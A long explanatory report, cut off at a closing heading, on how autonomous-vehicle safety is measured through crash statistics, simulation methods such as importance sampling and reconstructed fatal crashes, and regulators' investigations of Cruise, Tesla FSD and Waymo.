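Missing mileage is the largest gap in the crash reports, but there are others. Companies file several reports on the same crash, and some black out the entire description. The reports don't distinguish a remote employee who steers the car from one who only gives it advice. Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. Jang found that selecting crashes with no operator therefore selects almost only Waymo's. Towing is also an unreliable sign of a severe crash. Only the self-driving car was towed in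 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159, because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light bump.

In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, which should remove many trivial crashes from the data. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report their miles by month, place and type of supervision, and to describe injuries on the scale that police use. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

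### Evidence that arrived after release

None of this evidence existed when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove only about 74,000 driverless miles there that year. Human drivers would average 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's current Phoenix benchmark, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence of safety.

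Waymo would have needed about 1.5 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was no higher than that benchmark. It had driven about 930,000 by the end of 2022, so the public rode in the cars for more than two years before Waymo had enough miles to pass even this simple test. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, was the first broad comparison. It covered 7.1 million miles through October 2023 and included about three injury crashes.

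In 2020, Waymo had 6.1 million miles of driving supervised by trained operators. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, that was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rates of minor collisions, but too little to measure serious collisions.

Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses its safety framework to make release decisions. Good results on the road are evidence that the framework works, but a new software version has no driverless record of its own when it is first deployed.

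## Whether simulated driving can stand in for road miles

Developers can test a new software version in a simulator before it carries passengers. By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and, according to Waymo (2026), billions more in simulation. Simulated miles are cheap, and nobody gets hurt in them. But a simulated mile contains only what engineers, recordings or a trained model have put into it, so it can leave out things that happen on real roads.

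### Replaying a drive with a different ending

Suppose a self-driving car starts to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The test driver can see that she isn't going to cross, so he takes over and speeds up again. To find out what the software would have done, engineers give it the recorded sensor data and the car's position and speed at the takeover, then let it drive a simulated car from there.

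In the simulation, the car slows much more than it did on the road. The car behind it still moves as recorded, without braking, because it had no reason to brake on the road. The two cars end up overlapping, which looks like a crash. A real driver would probably have braked, so engineers replace the recorded follower with a model of a human driver that brakes or swerves after a short reaction delay. If the cars still collide, the engineers estimate how severe the crash would have been from its speed and angle.

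*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* applies this method to takeovers during 6.1 million supervised miles. More than 99.9% of the takeovers would have ended without contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, in addition to 18 that actually happened. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated, so a count of actual crashes alone would have missed them.

Each human model gave only one response, although a driver who reacted more slowly might have turned a near miss into a crash. In its paper, Waymo calls these simulations "informative, but not definitive". They are most believable in the first few seconds after a takeover, because the simulator has to generate more of the traffic as the simulated car strays further from the recorded drive.

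Engineers can also run a new software version through old recordings to look for situations that the previous version handled better. This quickly gives the new version a large record. However, the recordings contain dangerous moments only as often as the fleet encountered them, so nearly all the simulated driving will be uneventful.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling is a statistical method that avoids this waste. Engineers make dangerous situations much more frequent in the simulator than in real traffic, then give each result a weight that cancels the change. The estimated crash rate per trip is

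$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where

- $n$ is the number of simulated trips;
- $x_i$ is everything the other road users do on trip $i$;
- $I_i$ is 1 if the car crashes on that trip and 0 if it doesn't;
- $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that behavior in real traffic;
- $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the simulator.

For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one real trip in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in one in 50 of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one per 500,000 trips. Estimating that rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 crashes, which would take about 48 million ordinary trips.

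Now suppose that engineers put a dangerous cut-in into half of the simulated trips. Each crash then gets a weight of 1/5,000, which is the real frequency of cut-ins (1/10,000) divided by their frequency in the simulation (1/2). In 10,000 simulated trips, the car meets 5,000 cut-ins and crashes about 100 times, so the weights add up to 100/5,000, or 0.02. Dividing by 10,000 trips gives the true rate of one crash per 500,000 trips, with about 5,000 times fewer trips than the engineers would have needed without the added cut-ins.

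The saving depends on knowing which kinds of trips lead to crashes. The other 5,000 trips had no cut-in and no crash, but this shows only that the crash rate on such trips is probably below 3 in 5,000, a limit 300 times higher than the final estimate. If the car had a rare fault unrelated to cut-ins, it could easily fail to appear in these trips. The formula's estimate would still be right on average over many runs, but the estimate from a single run could be badly wrong.

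### Traffic trained to cause trouble

Real traffic is harder to sample than a single cut-in, because a trip involves many vehicles that each make a choice every fraction of a second. A trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all those choices. If the simulator altered every choice a little, hundreds of ratios would multiply together, and a few trips with enormous weights would dominate the estimate.

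The best-known solution is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles drive like ordinary people nearly all the time. A neural network sets when one of them might do something aggressive and how likely it is to do so. Since everything else stays natural, most of the ratios are exactly 1.

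Training this network was difficult because almost every moment of driving is safe and gives no information about how crashes happen. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the safe moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and trained on the rest. A network trained on all the data learned almost nothing, but the one trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes. In one of these crashes, three cars surrounded the test car, leaving it no room to escape.

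The researchers compared how many trips they needed in natural and in trained traffic to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

| Test | Trips in natural traffic | Trips in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per trip | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per trip | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
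| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car running the open-source software Autoware drove on an empty track while a computer fed it data about virtual vehicles, so it could collide with them without hitting anything real.

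On the 400-meter highway trips, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in trained traffic as in natural traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from 234 million natural trips, within the precision of the test, which is good evidence that the weighting corrects for the difference in traffic.

But the natural traffic was also simulated. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because, on average, it gives the same answer as this traffic. The comparison shows that their method reaches the simulator's answer faster, but that answer could still be wrong about real roads. They also varied only the road layout and the behavior of other vehicles, so their crash rates leave out crashes caused by fog or by mattresses falling off trucks.

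### Fatal crashes with one driver replaced

Engineers can reconstruct real fatal crashes instead of inventing dangerous traffic. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo was the client. The researchers excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside Waymo's operating domain, which left 72. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, in 91 simulations.

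If the original driver was speeding and Waymo's car kept to the limit, Waymo's car would reach the intersection later and miss the crash by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted its starting point so that the two vehicles would collide unless Waymo's car acted to avoid it. The other driver never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

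In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started them. Many of those drivers had run a red light or drifted off the road, so the software often only had to stop at the light or stay in its lane. The simulations show that the software doesn't make these human mistakes, but they can't show how often it makes mistakes of its own.

The other 39 simulations are more informative because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes, made four less severe, and was hit from behind in the remaining three, as the human drivers had been. In one of the four, it hit a left-turning car at 13 mph instead of 39 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%.

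Many of the original drivers may have been drunk or distracted, so Waymo also compared its software with the attentive simulated driver from its release tests. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used the 16 simulations in which Waymo's car had needed to brake hard or swerve. The software avoided 12 of these crashes and the attentive driver avoided 10. The software reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, and the attentive driver reduced it by 84%. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, but the risk was lower with Waymo's software in every case.

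These simulations can't be more accurate than the reconstructions. Police records seldom show where the other traffic was, so a reconstruction might leave out a parked van that hid the other car. Scanlon and colleagues note that some of the avoided crashes were close calls that a small change in speed or sensor noise could have turned into collisions. The study simulated average sensor performance, so it doesn't cover unusually poor performance.

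### Thousands of staged emergencies

A sample of 72 fatal crashes from one city is too small to test a new service. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo ran its software through more than 13,000 simulated emergencies before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In each one, another road user did something surprising, such as jumping out of the back of a delivery truck.

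Most of the simulations used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track, with mannequins in the more dangerous roles. Engineers could then change the speed or position of the other road users to make a crash more likely. They used fully simulated sensor data when a track test would have been too dangerous or the track lacked a feature they needed, such as a light rail line.

Waymo divided the emergencies into 35 groups, such as vehicles crossing the car's path. The software was required to do at least as well as the attentive driver in each group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury, and it did. The attentive driver was a demanding standard in one respect, because Waymo simulated it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counted only the best outcome.

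These tests can't produce a crash rate, because Waymo didn't weight the emergencies by how often they occur. They suit the other standard of safety, in which each known hazard is assessed separately.

Waymo also checked its scenario library against 419 collisions it had found by replaying test drivers' takeovers. In all of them, another road user had created the danger. Kusano and colleagues found that 106 of the collisions, or 25%, matched nothing in the library, even after more than ten years of road testing and a systematic analysis of possible conflicts. The missing situations were fairly ordinary, and 46 of them involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in ways Waymo hadn't included. Waymo added the missing situations, but it knew about them only because its cars had driven on those streets.

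### Simulators that generate the road

Developers have recently turned to world models, neural networks that generate what a car would see next. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a loop in which the network generates camera images from the previous ones and the car's planned movement, and the driving software reacts to these images by planning the next movement. The car can therefore leave the route of any recorded drive. But errors can build up, because the software responds to each generated image. If a cyclist fades out of the images, the car may speed up into the place where the cyclist should have been.

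In February 2026, Waymo introduced its own world model, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can move other road users, change the car's route, or type a request for a scene, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. They can also request a tornado or an elephant, even if Waymo's fleet has never encountered one.

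This is a real advance because a simulator no longer has to be limited to what the fleet has recorded. But somebody still has to think of simulating an elephant. Nobody knows how often a Waymo car will meet one, so engineers can't tell how much weight to give the result. It would also be hard to check the simulated lidar reading without scanning a real elephant. Waymo says the model stays realistic where reconstructions of recorded drives fail, but its announcement includes no measurements of realism.

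Another risk is that the driving software and the systems used to test it share blind spots. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic, which looks for bad driving, are all built on the same AI model. If that model represents some kind of object badly, the driving software could miss it, the simulator could fail to generate it properly, and the Critic could overlook the mistake. Genie 3's outside training should make this less likely for the simulator, but Waymo hasn't published how often all three fail together.

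### Measuring realism

A driving simulation can look realistic and still be a poor test of safety. If the other drivers in it always yielded, for example, dangerous software would look safe. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists a benchmark whose main lesson is that visual quality doesn't guarantee success at a task.

Researchers often instead measure how closely a model predicts the paths in recorded drives. But a model can predict recorded traffic well and still behave badly once its own actions affect what happens next. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) finds mounting evidence that prediction errors are a poor guide to the quality of an interactive simulation. They are also a poor guide to how well driving software performs. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites a study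 in which systems with similar prediction errors completed from 20% to 100% of their drives in difficult urban tests.

A better method is to compare the behavior of simulated and real traffic. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) does this for 1,715 vehicles in 288 difficult situations, comparing how hard they brake or accelerate, how fast they approach one another, and how many seconds they are from colliding. If real drivers often come within two seconds of a collision and simulated drivers hardly ever do, the simulated traffic is too gentle.

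The most direct test of a simulator is whether software that does badly in it also does badly on the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports such a test on six versions of the carmaker Xiaomi's driving software. The simulator ranked them in the same order as real-vehicle tests did, both for dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and for braking too late (−0.84). The correlations are presumably negative because a high score meant good driving on one scale and bad driving on the other.

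With only six versions, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. A simulator can also rank versions correctly and still give the wrong crash rate for all of them. If three versions crashed 1, 2 and 3 times per million miles in simulation but 10, 20 and 30 times on the road, the correlation would be perfect, and the simulator would be useful for choosing the best version. But anyone who used it to decide whether that version was safe enough would underestimate its crash rate tenfold.

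### Checking the simulator against the road

Waymo checks its simulations of staged emergencies by repeating about 70 of them on a test track with the same software before each new driverless service starts. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most tests, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. This rule sensibly allows the simulator to overestimate danger but not to underestimate it. However, the track tests use only soft targets, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting a real car would be dangerous, so other evidence is needed to show whether the simulator is accurate in high-speed crashes between vehicles.

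Track tests can't show how often something happens in traffic. In the example of dangerous cut-ins, the engineers assumed one per 10,000 trips. If the true rate were one per 2,000, the car would crash five times as often as they had estimated, and running more simulations wouldn't expose the mistake.

Only road data can supply that frequency. Some of that data can come from sensors outside the cars, though a fleet covers many more streets. According to CCAT (2023), a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, the simulated traffic at the university's Mcity test track draws on sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record how vehicles and pedestrians move.

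Measuring the frequency of cut-ins to within 20% requires observing about 96 of them, which takes about 960,000 real trips. Measuring how often the car crashes in a cut-in with the same precision then takes about 4,800 simulated cut-ins. Combining the two measurements gives a crash rate to within about 28%, using one-fiftieth as many road trips as waiting for 96 real crashes. This 50-fold reduction is large, but much smaller than the 5,000-fold speed-up in the simulator.

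The road trips in this example can also be supervised, because other drivers cut in about as often whether or not somebody is supervising the software. This makes a large supervised fleet much more useful for validation than its crash record suggests. If a trip averages ten miles, Tesla's customers would drive 960,000 trips in about eight hours at their spring 2026 pace. Tesla couldn't use those trips to measure directly how its software would perform without supervision, but it could measure how often the software would face each known danger.

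Engineers also need the fleet's road miles to reveal dangers that nobody has thought of or that the simulator gets wrong. Waymo has a world model, but still recalled thousands of robotaxis in 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Once a car has recorded a failure like this, engineers can simulate thousands of variations with different signs, speeds and lighting, and test every later version of the software on them.

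## What regulators' investigations found

Engineers can simulate variations of a failure only after someone has noticed it. Regulators' investigations help establish who noticed the failure, and whether more miles of driving or better structured tests would have revealed the hazard sooner.

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation. If it is still concerned, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, and it can then press the company to recall the cars. It can also open a recall query to check whether an earlier recall worked. Opening any of these investigations does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. Recalled robotaxis seldom need to go to a garage, because the company can change the software remotely, and it often does so before filing the recall paperwork. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, also investigates crashes, but it can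 only recommend changes.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but it is extremely dangerous when someone is under the car, because the car can drag them.

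Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month. It estimated that, without the recall's software change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles, which gave it a 5% to 40% chance of having even one such crash. The fleet could easily have driven twice as far without one. Cruise had also recently published a comparison in which its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, so average crash rates did not reveal the problem either.

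A structured test would have been more likely to expose the failure, but only if engineers had varied how the dummy reached the car and kept the test running after the first stop. If they had driven the car straight into a dummy, the software might have classified the crash correctly and remained stopped.

Cruise's handling of the evidence hurt the company as much as the crash did. The California DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24, saying among other things that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to review its conduct concluded that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators but poor internet connections had interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed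 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, admitted submitting a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Anyone relying on those first reports would have counted an ordinary pedestrian crash and missed the defect. All studies based on federal crash data depend on companies describing their own crashes honestly.

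### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in which conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust had reduced visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, by the end of the first stage on March 18, 2026. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

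The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when conditions such as glare impair its cameras, so it doesn't warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced a degradation detection system for this purpose when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

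Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and started developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its inquiry eleven months later, it still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars.

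Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tesla has the largest collection of driving data, but a developer can have a recording of a crash and still not count it.

More miles would have done little to expose this hazard. Tesla's customers had driven more than 8 billion miles with FSD by early 2026. At the rate Tesla reports, that implies about 1,600 major collisions, so nine crashes would barely change the average. The fleet must also have driven into low sun every day, but poor visibility can't trigger an upload if the car doesn't detect it. If the driver brakes in time, the event looks like any other takeover. One of Tesla's earlier upload triggers fired when radar and camera readings didn't match, but the fleet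 lost that check when Tesla stopped using radar.

Engineers could have tested for the hazard directly in 2021 by parking a car on a test track under a low sun or behind blown dust and driving another toward it. They could have measured how far away the software detected the parked car and how long before impact it warned the driver. Tesla may have done some of this. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on July 2, NHTSA asked the company for any validation in poor visibility from before or after the switch to cameras alone. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to alert the driver once something obscures the view.

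The letter also asks for information missing from the road record. NHTSA wants Tesla's mileage for every month since July 2024, broken down by driving mode, which would let it calculate rates per mile. The agency counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, while Tesla's safety page uses a 5-second window. NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla means by "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents, and whether the definition has changed. Engineers normally use the word for things a new version does worse than the old one.

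NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title alone doesn't show what Tesla knew about the risks of removing radar.

### Red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into FSD breaking traffic laws. It covers about 2.9 million cars and started from 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, and others had entered lanes for oncoming traffic. By early December, NHTSA had about 80 reports.

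Fleet data is better suited to detecting red-light violations than failures caused by glare. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tesla's customers meet ten million red lights a day and the software runs one in a million of them. There would be ten violations a day, but a planned test of 10,000 red lights would have a 99% chance of finding none. Someone counting violations across the fleet would find the failure within hours.

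Several of the reported violations happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Fleet data can reveal trouble spots like this one. Engineers would still have to find out which feature of the intersection caused the errors and test other intersections that share it, because fixing the problem at one location would not fix it elsewhere.

### Waymo and school buses

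When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes the problem to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Waymo's software already included features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and these had caused no trouble around stopped school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. It then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get it out of the way.

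The faulty version would have passed a test that ended once the car stopped for the bus. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to keep the bus there, with its lights flashing, for as long as children take to board.

Waymo's staged release didn't catch the problem either. The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. Waymo later linked the fault to 12 traffic citations issued over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a first stage of 200,000 miles would have had only about a 16% chance of producing even one.

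Waymo's monitoring found the first event that the company attributes to the fault, which happened on September 22. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car, possibly the same one, drove around a school bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA had only that one report, but it inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

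Austin's school district had videos of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses from as early as the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. That was weeks before the new version reached most of the fleet. Some cars in Austin may have received it early, or the cars may have had another problem with buses that the recall report doesn't describe.

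Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix in stages between November 5 and 17, and on December 2 it decided to file a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

### Incidents after the fix

The school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had changed the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations and was again asking Waymo to stay off the streets at school pick-up and drop-off times, School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue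 to illegally pass school buses* reports.

Deployment data is well suited to testing a fix like this. The fault had caused about one citation per 1.2 million miles, so about 3.5 million miles without a citation would have shown with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo's fleet drove that far in under two weeks. The test would have been valid only if those weeks fell during the school term and the police kept issuing citations as before.

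A violation on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

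Testing only the driving software would not have revealed this hazard, because the car stopped correctly and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo's safety case is supposed to cover remote staff as well as software. A test of the whole service would show assistants video of buses at awkward angles and measure how often they answered wrongly. It would also examine whether the car should act on an answer that contradicts what its cameras show. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them after following the Waymo car.

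In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

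Waymo and NHTSA could both be right. The incidents after the fix may have happened mostly in the winter, before later improvements worked. But a citation requires somebody to see the violation and write it up, and the months since March include a long summer break. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove on too early. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

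### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, the cars would slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

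The affected cars' production dates go back to March 2022, so some may have had this weakness for up to four years. Accumulating miles was a slow way to find it, because cars rarely encounter deep flooding on high-speed roads. A planned test would have been much quicker. The car had already detected the hazard, so engineers only needed to check its response, which they could have done in simulation.

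The restriction was still reasonable, because Waymo didn't yet know how to make the cars handle floods safely. It removed floods from the operating domain instead. How well this works depends on how accurate the weather forecasts are and whether Waymo knows which roads flood.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes:

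| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 | One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix. |
| April 19 | Five cars did the same. |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. |
| October 1 to November 6 | Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents. |
| November 9 | There were three more. |

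The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two from Rivers. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, probably because cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same roadworks.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, allowed more of it after improving the service's response to closures, and restricted it again in May. It recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to the recall report, the May incidents happened because the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new software was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

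In November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11. A spokesperson called the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that it followed earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

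Waymo then took its cars off freeways in other states too. It filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerned cars failing to remain stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already fixed with new software. The company stressed that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

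Roadworks are a known hazard. The German PEGASUS project gave temporary changes to the road their own layer in its scenarios. Waymo also says it had been driving on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there. Its published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so the good results couldn't have revealed a problem on freeways.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its correction works. There were 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days up to November 9. At the same scale of service, about 11 days without an incident would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, or somewhat longer because the incidents come in clusters. But Waymo can't return at that scale until it has shown that the correction works, and it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. If those tests covered a fiftieth of the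 earlier mileage, the same evidence would take about a year and a half. Waymo could build many kinds of lane closure on a test track, and simulate many more, in far less time.

### The child in Santa Monica

Most of these cases involved no injury. But on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, and the agency opened an investigation five days later.

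NHTSA's first summary described a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a slightly different account, based on video. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond a stretch where the limit was 15 mph.

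Waymo said that its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's model. If that is right, the software reacted very well. But the comparison doesn't address whether 17 mph was too fast for driving past a line of cars outside a school. With a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 24 feet to stop from 17 mph and 11 feet from 10 mph.

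A single crash can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around schools, and Waymo's average record with pedestrians is very good. More miles would eventually settle the comparison, but more children would be injured in the meantime. Structured tests can show how a car's speed affects what happens to a child who appears at different distances. Someone still has to decide how slowly a car should pass a school, and that is partly a question for the public.

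### Rules that conflict

In several of these cases, the software put a reasonable goal ahead of a more important one. Cruise's car cleared the lane when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo's cars tried to get out of a school bus's way when they should have waited, and some entered construction zones because they were avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

A scenario library can easily miss this kind of failure if each test covers one rule. A car might pass every test for stopping at school buses and every test for letting buses through, then choose wrongly when both rules apply. Engineers can look for such conflicts by testing rules in pairs. Thirty driving rules make 435 pairs, so engineers could simulate many versions of each. Some conflicts would still be missed because they involve three rules or a mistake in perception, but testing pairs would be a sensible addition to a safety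 case.

Waymo's safety process did not prevent the failures. Its release criteria cover traffic violations, yet the August 2025 version passed review with the school bus fault. A safety case depends on its writers asking the right questions. Waymo's safety case isn't public, so an outsider would have had trouble checking which questions the company asked.

### What outsiders can see

Austin's school district could check Waymo's record because its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. They record every such vehicle, whether or not the car's own software detects a violation.

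Comparing two independent records also gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the district's bus cameras record 20 violations, the company's monitoring records 15, and 12 appear in both. The company has found 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all violations, its 15 are 60% of the total, so the total is about 25. The two records contain 23 different violations between them, so about two are in neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both records tend to miss the same incidents, such as those on foggy mornings.

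In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident. The answers would allow part of this calculation. If Waymo heard about most of the incidents from schools and police, its monitoring was missing many incidents. If it had already found nearly all of them, the main problem was deciding what to do about them.

Few hazards are recorded as well as those that bus cameras capture. For example, nobody outside Tesla can count how often FSD failed to detect glare and the driver braked in time.

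### How the companies answer

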